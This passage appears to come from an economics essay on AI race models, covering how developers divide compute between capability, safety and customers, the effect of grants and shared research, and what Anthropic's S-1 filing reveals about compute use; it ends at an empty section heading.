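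There is little evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

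The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe choices were about as common with a maximum risk of 60 percent as with 90, and participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of decisions by 338 participants, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That effect was barely significant in one full specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The paper's title therefore emphasizes falling behind more than the results justify. The players also had no budget to divide, so the experiment only loosely supports the account of leads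 given here.

### A lab that also serves customers

Developers can also take compute for safety from a third use of the budget, serving customers. Suppose that each developer in the running example has 5 more units for this. Moving one of them to safety reduces the developer's sales, but it raises survival from 76 to 81 percent and leaves the odds of winning even. Taking the unit from capability instead would lower the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 46 percent.

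Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026) compares these two sources in detail. It models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. During this period a single lab divides its compute so that

x + s + i = 1,

where x, s and i are the shares (not amounts) that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Left alone, the lab puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into customers, and reaches the end of the takeoff in 18 months.

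The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes with earlier ones, the hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

(h + k·v)·e^(−K).

The first term, h, is the risk per month of operating a system at a given capability. The second is the risk k from each step up in capability, multiplied by the speed v at which the lab takes those steps. Safety knowledge, K, reduces both terms in the same proportion. Slower progress therefore adds months of exposure at each level but no extra risk from the steps themselves.

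Each month safety knowledge grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)].

Half of the learning at the original safety share comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. After 18 months at a 5 percent share, K is 1.55 and the hazard is 21 percent of what it would be without any safety knowledge. At a 14.8 percent share, the hazard would be 12 percent of that no-knowledge level.

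A regulator chooses the shares to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service. In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The value of service rises with the square root of customers' compute, so keeping 88.5 percent of the value requires 0.885², or about 78 percent, of the compute. The customer share can therefore fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, which raises the safety share to 14.8 percent. If the lab holds these shares throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent and no capability arrives late.

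### Should customers or capability research pay?

The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research. Halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff only from month 18 to month 22.1, because the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute and total compute keeps growing.

Gan compares taking compute for safety from research with taking it from customers at the allocation just described, where safety already has 14.8 percent of compute. Moving a percentage point from research reduces cumulative hazard 25 percent more than moving one from customers. Either move adds the same amount of safety work, but slowing research also allows more learning before each dangerous level is reached. Slower research lengthens exposure too, but at this allocation the benefit from the extra learning is more than five times that harm.

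Slowing research also hurts customers. They get better models later, and capability research ends later, which delays the release of its compute. How much this second delay matters depends on whether the released chips can serve customers. The customer share rises to 95 percent after the takeoff if all of them can do so immediately, but returns to 45 percent if none can, perhaps because the lab built them for training.

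Moving compute from customers to safety lowers Gan's index of customer services by 39.3 units per unit of share. Moving it from research lowers the index by 66.1 units if all the released compute can serve customers and by 37.1 if none can. Taking compute from research removes 25 percent more hazard, so research is the better source as long as the loss is less than about 49 units, which is 1.25 times 39.3. The loss reaches that level at the funding threshold, where customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. Above this threshold, customers are the better source of extra safety compute, while below it capability research is better and should contribute too.

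The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. In the table, a higher number makes it more likely that capability research should pay.

| Change from the baseline | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Research speed responds weakly to compute (exponent 0.3, not 0.5) | 98.2% |
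| Research speed responds fully to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra service loses value faster (exponent 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9% |
| Extra service loses value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

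A threshold above 100 percent means that research is the better source regardless of what the released chips can do. Taking a percentage point from research causes little delay when research already has a large share or responds weakly to compute. When most safety learning happens without dedicated compute, extra safety compute adds little, but extra time still helps. If safety research is very unproductive, extra time adds more exposure than protection, and customers become the better source.

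A larger service budget strengthens the case for taking compute from research, because customers lose more with each further unit as their remaining compute shrinks. Once the budget allows customers to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking the next unit from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if all the released compute can serve them.

The most doubtful input may be how quickly extra service loses value. Gan uses a square root for the baseline, but also cites estimates that a one percent rise in the price of AI output reduces demand by just over one percent in the short run. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, that implies an exponent near zero. An exponent of 0.1 puts the threshold at almost 60,000 percent, so safety should draw on capability research in every case. Customers may respond more strongly over longer periods,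 which would lower the threshold. If the starting research share is above 64 percent, drawing on research sacrifices less value whatever happens to the released chips. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as suggesting a share in that range, although they group free users and internal use with research.

### Why early safety spending is worth more

Changing when the lab does its safety work lowers the risk further without increasing the total loss to customers. One rule puts 25.8 percent of compute into safety until the lab is 30 percent of the way to the final capability level, and 5 percent afterwards. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent. The best twelve-stage rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety, returns to 5 percent by the halfway point, and lowers the probability to 51 percent. In a second version of the scenario, where the original risk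 is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. The funding threshold stays at 63.5 percent, because changing the original risk multiplies every hazard by the same factor.

Safety knowledge is more useful the earlier the lab gains it, because it protects the lab for whatever remains of the takeoff. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early on, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are weaker. Discounting at 3 percent a year gives early services slightly more weight, but far too little to matter. When the regulator is free to adjust both shares, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month.

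"Early" refers to capability, which advances slowly at first. Under Gan's formula for the pace of progress, the lab takes about 12 of the 18 months to get 30 percent of the way and about 15 to get halfway, so customers give up compute for most of the takeoff.

When customers are allowed to lose more of their services, the best rules also slow capability research, mostly at the beginning. An early cut delays every later capability level, so the lab knows more about safety when it reaches each one. The cut adds exposure only while systems are still fairly safe. If customers may lose 69.1 percent of their services and can use all the released compute, allowing cuts to research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 21 percent. With the smaller service budget, allowing these cuts lowers the probability under the best twelve-stage rule by less than one percentage point.

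The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most in the later part of the takeoff, because the risks are higher then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff but leaves safety research no more productive. Safety productivity would have to more than triple during the takeoff before the ratio of safety to customer compute could start to rise, and even that might not be enough. The case for early safety spending is therefore fairly robust within the model. It would be weaker if the lab learned little about powerful systems from early work on weak ones, a variation the paper considers separately.

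A regulator may have to commit to a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests constant rules under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work does not also advance capability, the rule chosen in advance is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant rule chosen with full knowledge. In the main case, the gap is 5.4 points if a fifth of safety compute also counts as capability research, and 5.9 points if safety research also speeds up as total compute grows. Such spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so an informed regulator could require more safety work for the same loss of services.

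### Where the inputs come from

The probabilities come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The AI Futures Project offered an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of AI takeover "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also suggested that regulation based on risk assessments might reduce the chance to about 40 percent. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to set the productivity of safety research. If the pause instead lowered the risk to 30 percent, the best twelve-stage rule paid for by customers would leave a 43 percent chance of catastrophe. If it lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best such rule would leave a 58 percent chance.

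The model has one regulated lab with no aims of its own, and it omits any response from rivals. The 12-month deadline stands in for a competitor that might overtake the lab. In a race, taking a unit of compute from capability research would also reduce the lab's chance of finishing first, so a lab choosing for itself would be keener than the regulator to take compute for safety from customers instead. Gan's companion paper models competing labs, but it holds each lab's research share constant over time.

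The author, an economist at Texas A&M University, discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code for the calibration and simulations, and edit the draft. He says he checked all the output. Readers can recompute the funding threshold from the published costs, as above, but they can't confirm the hazard functions this way because the author assumed them.

### When customer revenue is outside the race

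A developer can move compute from customers to safety without slowing its other research only if the lost sales don't reduce its compute later. Gan leaves revenue out of the model and argues that labs buy compute long before they use it, mostly under commitments lasting several years. On this argument, a lab that lost sales might eventually build less compute, but not before the takeoff was over.

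This argument is strongest for a short race in which the lab has already ordered and financed its chips. It is weaker over 18 months in which total compute grows eightfold, because the lab has to pay for new chips as they arrive. If sales fall, it must find the money elsewhere or buy fewer chips. The timing of the best rules makes this worse. The rule that switches once gives customers 24 percent of compute instead of 45 percent for about a year, which leaves a long time for the lost revenue to affect later purchases.

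In the running example, suppose each developer moves one unit from customers to safety before the race, the safety work keeps its full value, and the lost revenue would have bought ρ units for the race budget of 10. Each developer then has 10 − ρ units to divide plus one unit of completed safety work, for a total of 11 − ρ. If ρ is 1, the total is still 10, so developers divide it as before, with 3.22 units of safety in all, and customers lose compute without any gain in safety. If ρ is 1.5, the total falls to 9.5 and safety falls to 3.11. Taking compute from customers increases the resources available for the race only if ρ is below 1.

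Selling less AI output need not reduce revenue much. If demand falls by only slightly more than one percent when the price rises by one percent, the higher price makes up for almost all of the lost sales. This could hold if every developer cut its services together and the demand estimate described the whole market. A developer that cut alone would probably lose customers to its rivals and bear most of the loss itself.

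Serving customers can also advance capability directly. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could train on logs of its customers' conversations with its models, or buy back data that customers had generated with them. It would bar companies subject to its proposed limits from doing either. But customer use can also help safety, since in Gan's model some of the learning that needs no dedicated compute comes from studying deployed models. In the model, this learning continues at the same rate however few customers the lab serves, so the model may understate the downside of cutting services.

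## When safety draws on separate resources

Under a fixed budget, every unit a developer spends on safety is one it can't spend on capability. This tradeoff weakens or disappears if developers can buy more units, if safety has its own units, or if someone else pays for safety. The comparisons here keep the running example's formulas for winning and survival and change only where the resources come from. Except where noted, there are two developers, no catastrophe loss (D = 0) and no extra danger from stronger systems (θ = 0).

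### Buying inputs at a price

In a purchased-input model with a price of 1 per unit, each developer's payoff is

uᵢ = V·qᵢσᵢ − (xᵢ + sᵢ).

It keeps buying until one more unit in either use would add exactly 1 to its expected prize. For two identical developers this gives

(1 + s)² = V/2 and x = Vσ/4.

With a prize of 50, each developer buys 4 units of safety and 10 of capability, and survival is 80 percent. With a prize of 200, each buys 9 units of safety and 45 of capability. Survival rises to 90 percent, although safety's share of the total falls from 29 to 17 percent.

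A developer with a fixed budget of 14 or 54 would divide it just as a buyer spending the same total would. The developer's condition for the best split, s(1 + s) = 2x, holds in both cases, since 4 × 5 = 2 × 10 and 9 × 10 = 2 × 45. Quadrupling the prize changes nothing for a developer limited to 14 units, but it leads a buyer to increase total spending from 14 to 54. The extra spending makes the race safer in this example, but it would make the race more dangerous if danger grew quickly enough with capability, as a larger fixed budget would.

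When developers lose something in a catastrophe, a more valuable prize can make the race safer if they can buy more compute, but more dangerous if their compute is fixed. With a catastrophe loss of D = 200 and a prize of V = 50, developers who can buy compute choose 10.2 units of safety and 11.4 of capability, and survival is 91 percent. If the prize rises to 200, they buy 13.1 units of safety and survival rises to 93 percent. If they were limited to the 21.6 units they bought at the lower prize, they would instead shift units from safety to capability, which would reduce safety to 7.1 units and survival to 88 percent.

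The two models give nearly the same results when the price of inputs changes. If the price doubles, buyers facing a prize of 50 (with D = 0 again) cut safety to 2.54 units. Developers with a fixed 14 units of money can then afford only 7 units of compute, and they put 2.53 into safety. Survival falls from 80 to 72 percent in both models because the buyers still spend about 14 in total. A real developer's response to a bigger prize or a gift of cash would be better evidence of which model fits.

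Economists have compared the two assumptions outside AI. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, compares conflict models, in which agents divide a fixed resource between producing goods and fighting over them, with rent-seeking models, in which agents pay to fight for an outside prize. In the conflict models, agents who fight more produce less, much as developers in a race who put more into capability put less into safety. Each agent also fights harder as more agents join. In the simplest version, two agents each put half of their resource into fighting, and five each put in 80 percent. In the rent-seeking models, each agent spends less as more join, from 25 percent of the prize with two agents to 16 percent with five. Neary (1997), in *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict*, also finds that, where the two are comparable,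 agents tend to spend relatively more on the contest in the conflict model.

The same contrast appears in the running example. When a third developer with 14 units joins, each developer's capability spending rises from 10 to 10.5. When a third buyer joins a race for a prize of 50, capability spending falls from 10 to 8.4, because each buyer expects to win less often. Safety falls in both cases, to 3.5 units and 3.1. A fourth buyer would stay out, since its expected winnings would not cover its spending. A developer with a fixed budget has no such reason to leave, because its units are worth nothing to it outside the race. (The purchased-input model of Jensen and colleagues leaves out entry and exit.)

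Safety spending may also bring in revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI system to firms, which bear safety-related costs when they use it. These firms will pay more for a safer system, so the provider invests in safety for profit, and competition among the firms generally raises that investment. The paper's main model has only one provider, so it does not establish that competing developers would behave the same way.

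### Resources that only safety work can use

Suppose instead that each developer has 10 units that only capability work can use and 4 that only safety work can use. The safety units might be specialists who know little about training stronger models. Survival is again 80 percent, but now safety stays at 4 units even with a larger prize, a third developer or a more decisive lead. If each developer instead had a single budget of 14 units, making the odds of winning depend on the fifth power of capability spending would cut safety to 1.8 units and survival to 64 percent.

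Giving developers more capability units does not affect survival here, because stronger systems are no more dangerous. If danger does grow with capability, ring-fencing can lower survival by preventing developers from moving new capability units to safety. When θ = 1, the odds of survival are s/x. As shown earlier, developers with 10 units each put 6.67 into safety, and doubling their whole budget leaves survival at 67 percent. If that split were ring-fenced and only the capability units doubled, survival would fall to 50 percent.

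Once the chance of survival falls to 50 percent, developers would not use any more capability units, even free ones. One percent more capability raises the chance of winning by half a percent, and at 50 percent survival it lowers the chance of surviving by the same amount. Developers' fear of losing the prize therefore still limits the damage, but only after the chance of survival has fallen a long way.

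### Grants that developers can offset

A funder might try to ring-fence safety work by giving developers resources labelled for it. Whether this succeeds depends on what the developers do with their own money.

Each developer in the running example has 10 units and puts 3.22 into safety. Suppose each receives 2 more units labelled for safety. A developer can spend the whole grant on safety and still cut its own contribution. It then behaves as if it had 12 unrestricted units, putting 3.62 into safety in total. Safety spending rises by only 0.41 units and capability spending by 1.59, and survival goes from 76 to 78 percent. If the developers had kept up their own contributions, survival would have reached 84 percent.

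The label binds if the developer would want less safety than the grant provides even after withdrawing its whole contribution. For two developers with budgets of B, a grant of g units binds when

g(1 + g) > 2B.

For budgets of 10, the threshold is 4 units. Up to that size, a grant has the same effect as an unrestricted gift. Beyond it, developers have no safety spending of their own left to withdraw, so each further unit adds a full unit of safety. A grant of 6 units therefore produces 6 units of safety, but also lets the developer move the 3.22 units it once spent on safety into capability. At the higher stakes used earlier (V = 100 and D = 200), the threshold rises to 7.26 units, because developers would spend more on safety without a grant and so have more to withdraw.

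If developers buy their inputs, a small grant of safety has no effect on the race. At a prize of 50, a developer that receives 2 units of safety buys 2 instead of 4 and keeps the money it saves.

Below the threshold, a grant can do slight harm. If danger grows with the square of capability (θ = 2), the same 2-unit grant lowers survival from 77.1 to 77.0 percent, because developers use part of the freed budget to build more dangerous systems. If θ = 0 but only one developer gets the grant, its capability rises by 1.44 units and its rival cuts safety from 3.22 units to 3.10.

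Funders get more safety for the same money by paying part of the cost of each unit than by giving a lump sum. The half-price credit discussed earlier costs 2.5 units per developer and raises safety from 3.22 units to 5. A labelled grant of the same size would raise it only to 3.72. Public-finance economists make the same distinction between matching grants, which change relative prices, and lump-sum grants. Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1979), in *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants*, report that the evidence generally confirms that matching grants raise spending more per dollar.

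### Why labelled money sticks more than theory predicts

Their other prediction was that a lump-sum grant to a local government would have much the same effect on public spending as an equal rise in residents' incomes, since officials could use the grant to cut taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reviews the evidence that this prediction failed. An extra dollar of personal income raises local public spending by about 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raises it by 30 cents to a dollar. The name comes from the economist Arthur Okun's remark that money seems to stick where it hits.

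Some of this could come from funders giving money to places that already wanted to spend more. Inman therefore gives weight to four studies of funding changes that were plausibly unrelated to local spending plans. Three found lasting effects. For example, American states spent 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry on tobacco control, while extra personal income had almost no effect on that spending. The fourth study found that school districts spent all of an extra dollar of federal aid in the first year, but that this effect had disappeared after three years, with most of the new aid going back to voters through lower local taxes. More recently, *The Flypaper Sticks Even When Aid Travels Overseas* (Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury, 2021) found that a dollar of foreign aid raises the recipient government's spending by 21 to 42 cents.

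Most of these studies show that money stays in the public sector, not that it stays with one purpose there. Hastings and Shapiro (2018) provide a closer test in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, which studies an American programme whose benefits can buy only groceries. They show that a household wanting to spend more on food than its benefit should treat the benefit as cash, by the same logic as the threshold for grants above. But in purchase records from nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain, each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, while a dollar of cash raised it by no more than 10 cents. The difference remained among households whose benefits were smaller than their earlier food spending.

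If 55 percent of the 2-unit safety grant stuck in the same way, safety would rise by 1.1 units instead of 0.41, and survival would reach 81 percent instead of 78. But the reasons money sticks may not carry over to an AI developer. Hastings and Shapiro find that their results fit mental accounting, in which people keep separate budgets for different purposes. Inman thinks the best explanation for governments is political, since voters cannot fully control what officials do with a grant. Something similar could happen in a company if a safety team controls its own grant and managers find it hard to take resources away. However, a developer's finance staff may be less prone to mental accounting than a household, and in a race they have a reason to look for resources to move.

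In the running example, a developer that honoured the label while its rival offset the grant would win safely 37.5 percent of the time. Offsetting too would raise that to 39.2 percent. If both honoured the label, each would win safely 42 percent of the time. So developers would gain if all of them were kept from offsetting, though each is tempted to offset its own grant. A delay in offsetting may help a little. If developers took three years to offset a grant, as the school districts did, a short race could end before then.

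Offsetting a grant is different from diverting it. Inman describes school aid in Uganda, where at first only 15 cents of each dollar reached the schools because district officials captured the rest. After the amounts were published and village councils were given the power to monitor them, the schools received 85 cents. Publishing what happens to a safety grant might prevent that kind of diversion, but a developer could account for the whole grant and still withdraw its own money from safety. To detect that, a funder would need to know what the developer would have spent without the grant.

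### Safety research that every developer can use

A public or charitable body could instead do the research itself and give the results to everyone. Suppose it produces safety work worth 2 units to any developer that adopts it. Each developer then has the same incentive to cut its own safety work as it would with a grant of 2 units, and safety again rises by 0.41. This costs less than grants because the body pays for the 2 units only once, whereas grants would cost 4 units for two developers and 10 for five.

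A better method, unlike a finished result, has the same effect as lowering the price of safety. If free research made each unit of a developer's own safety work twice as effective, it would raise safety as much as the half-price credit does, because the developer would still have to do the work to benefit.

Outside funding may add the most in areas of safety research where developers do little themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that markets probably undersupply exploratory safety research, because its benefits spill over to other firms and most of its costs come up front. Economists often justify public research grants on those grounds. The paper says it is unclear how much exploratory research safety will need, compared with incremental improvements to existing methods. But if developers do almost no exploratory research, outside funding can displace very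 little of their own spending on it.

For example, suppose developers face a separate risk that their own safety work doesn't affect, and the chance of surviving it is 80 percent. Combining this with the 76 percent from the running example gives an overall survival chance of 61 percent. If shared research raises the chance of surviving the separate risk to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 69 percent. When D = 0, the developers don't change how they divide their budgets, because the improvement raises the payoff from every division by the same proportion.

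### When racing takes compute from customers

In all these cases, a developer decides how much to spend on safety or has an amount set aside for it. In Gan's November 2026 paper on competing labs, safety stays at 5 percent of compute, and the compute for racing comes from customers' share rather than from safety.

With its symbols changed to match earlier ones, each lab's payoff is

uᵢ = e^(−H) · e^(−rTᵢ) · (V·qᵢ + W).

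H is the industry's cumulative hazard, so the first factor is the chance that no catastrophe occurs. Tᵢ is the month in which the lab completes the takeoff, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. A lab keeps value W whether or not it wins the prize V, which is three times as large as W. A catastrophe at any lab destroys W and V for every lab. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one third of the time if all three finish together.

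The common rule described earlier maximizes the labs' joint payoff and lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. It cuts research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent but leaves safety at 5 percent, so someone monitoring only the safety share would see no difference.

Gan attributes the difference in risk to competition for the prize and to the shared hazard, which each lab only partly takes into account. Removing each factor separately gives the following results.

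| What drives the labs | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as though every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large.

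The split also depends on the scenario. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, for an average of 44. Gan sets the contest's strength to produce a 50 percent research share, so the contest necessarily accounts for whatever discounting and the shared hazard do not. If the contest were half as strong, labs would put 8 percent into research and the risk would be 49 percent. The finding that both forces matter therefore deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

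The common rule achieves less if a foreign competitor limits how long the labs can wait. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. One lab acting alone achieves even less. If it adopts the 0.06 percent research share, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

### What happens when every lab must do more safety work

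Gan also considers raising every lab's safety share from outside. Under racing, the risk falls from 75.0 percent to 67.5 percent at a 10 percent share and to 53.6 percent at a 25 percent share. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk at a 25 percent share would be 4.1 percent.

Labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. At a 25 percent safety share, they raise research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Recalculated from the paper's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if research had stayed at 50 percent of compute, so the faster race undoes roughly a quarter of the improvement. More safety knowledge leaves less hazard for further delay to remove, so each lab has less reason to wait.

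In a fixed-budget race, a lab that had to put 25 percent of its budget into safety instead of 5 would have less left for capability. In this scenario, safety and research both grow, and customers lose all their compute. After that, any further compute required for safety would have to come from research, which would put the labs back in a fixed-budget race.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits could lower risk by increasing safety work, but each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow labs to the common rule's pace, because no lab could get ahead of the others. Gan warns that in practice releases are delayed, leave some research private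 and reach foreign rivals.

A policy that protects only safety budgets would therefore miss the danger from speed. But the model does not show that labs would protect their safety shares. Gan says that holding safety fixed "does real work" in the results. The labs' payoff places no value on customer services, so a lab free to choose would move the compute used for them into safety, and would then be dividing a fixed budget between safety and research. Whether a lab in a real race would cut safety or customer services depends on how much it values each, which the model assumes.

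### Predictions under each assumption

The first three rows of the table start from the running example, with 10 units of capability, 4 of safety and 80 percent survival. The last row starts from Gan's race at 75 percent risk. His model has no prices and treats compute as given, so two of the row's entries are inferences from his equations. Research speed in those equations depends on the total compute that labs put into research. If their compute doubled, labs could halve the research share, keep the same speed and leave more compute for customers. If their compute halved, they would raise the share to its 95 percent ceiling and race almost as fast as before.

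| Where safety's resources come from | Larger prize | Budget doubles | Input price doubles | Outside grant for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed budget of 14 | No change if D = 0; less safety if D > 0 | Safety 6.1, survival 86% | Safety 2.5, survival 72% | 2 units: safety 4.4, survival 81% |
| Purchases at a market price | Prize of 200 instead of 50: safety 9, survival 90% | No change, since developers already buy all they want | Safety 2.5, survival 72% | 2 units: no change, since developers buy 2 fewer |
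| Ring-fenced, with 10 for capability and 4 for safety | No change | Capability units only: no change if θ = 0, less survival if θ > 0. Safety units only: survival 89% | Ring-fenced money: survival 67%. Ring-fenced chips or staff: no change | 2 units: safety 6, survival 86% |
| Fixed share of compute, with customers giving way | Prize three times as large: research 95%, risk 81% | Research share halves, risk unchanged | Research share reaches 95%, risk almost unchanged | Safety share raised from 5% to 25%: risk 54% |

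## Whether real budgets are fixed, and whether spare money reaches safety

The predictions in the last table depend on whether a developer's resources are fixed and whether they can move freely between uses. The best evidence on both points comes from the S-1 registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. A company files an S-1 before selling shares to the public, and must describe its finances and the risks to investors in it.

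### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic's compute resembles the fungible stock in the models. Gan quotes the S-1, which describes "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans for the whole pool rather than for each workload. Demand has historically exceeded capacity, so assigning a chip to one purpose usually leaves another short of compute.

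Anthropic's computing capacity is probably not fully interchangeable. The company warns in its S-1 that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. It also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and moving work between different kinds of chips can take engineers' time. Anthropic does not disclose in the S-1 how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

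The accounts show roughly where the money went. Tom's Hardware calculated the figures below from the S-1, and the rows for free access and research are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
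| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

Gan uses the same accounts to estimate that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures are upper limits because they treat the entire cost of serving customers as compute, and some of it may not be. Because they measure dollars, they would also misstate how computing power is divided if customers' work ran on cheaper or more expensive hardware than research.

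The remaining 73 percent or more covers capability research, but also free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and whatever the company spends on safety research. Compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years, and about 70 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use. As Anthropic's budget grew, customers received more compute but a much smaller share of it. The accounts don't show how much of the increase went to safety.

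### What the 6 percent figure counts

The only figure for safety covers a single week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research and development carried out by AI itself.

Anthropic made the measurement itself, and Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labels. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The company also cautioned that the share does not measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese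 technology outlet IT之家. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute. If research takes at most 73 percent of all compute, safety gets at most about 4.4 percent of the total, assuming that the week was typical and that spending fairly reflects chip use. Gan's model starts with 5 percent of all compute in safety and 50 percent in capability, which makes safety 9 percent of research compute. The model therefore starts with a somewhat larger share for safety than the one based on Anthropic's labels, although the counting rule could explain some of the difference.

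On these numbers, doubling safety compute would slow capability research only slightly. If the extra 6 percentage points all came from the other 94, capability research would lose 6.4 percent of its compute. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, it would slow by 3.2 percent. In the running example, where win probability depends directly on capability spending, if only one of two equal rivals made this cut, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 48.4 percent.

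A low safety share, like a falling one, does not necessarily mean that a developer is reckless. In the running example (with D = 0 and θ = 0), two developers with budgets of about 500 units each would choose a 6 percent share, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 97 percent. Two developers with 10 units each would choose the same share if the contest were so decisive that the odds of winning depended on the twentieth power of capability spending, but their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 38 percent. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need to know what the safety work achieves and how much a small lead is worth.

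### What other developers disclose

No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable safety share. OpenAI's earlier figure of 20 percent was a pledge about future use. The table draws on Gan and on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Epoch AI paper measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and describes its estimates as tentative.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | What is known about its use | Published safety share |
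|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million H100s or more | At most 27% of spending for paying customers in early 2026 | About 6% of research compute in one week |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | About half of 2025 compute spending on research and development | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear, but probably under half of Google's total | Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business | None known |
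| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unclear; Meta owned about 2.3 million in all | Outside estimates gave frontier AI about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 | None known |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly in two data centres, one of which it later rented to Anthropic | None known |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that figure into a number of chips. Epoch AI also estimated how OpenAI divided its spending. According to an earlier estimate, research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so the division can change a lot within a year.

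For Google and Meta, even the size of the AI lab's budget is uncertain. Both companies run advertising and recommendation systems on chips similar to those their labs use, and Google also rents chips to outside customers. Either company could give its lab much more compute without buying chips by moving them from its other businesses, so the lab's budget is fixed only if the parent company's managers refuse to do this.

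### How fast budgets grow

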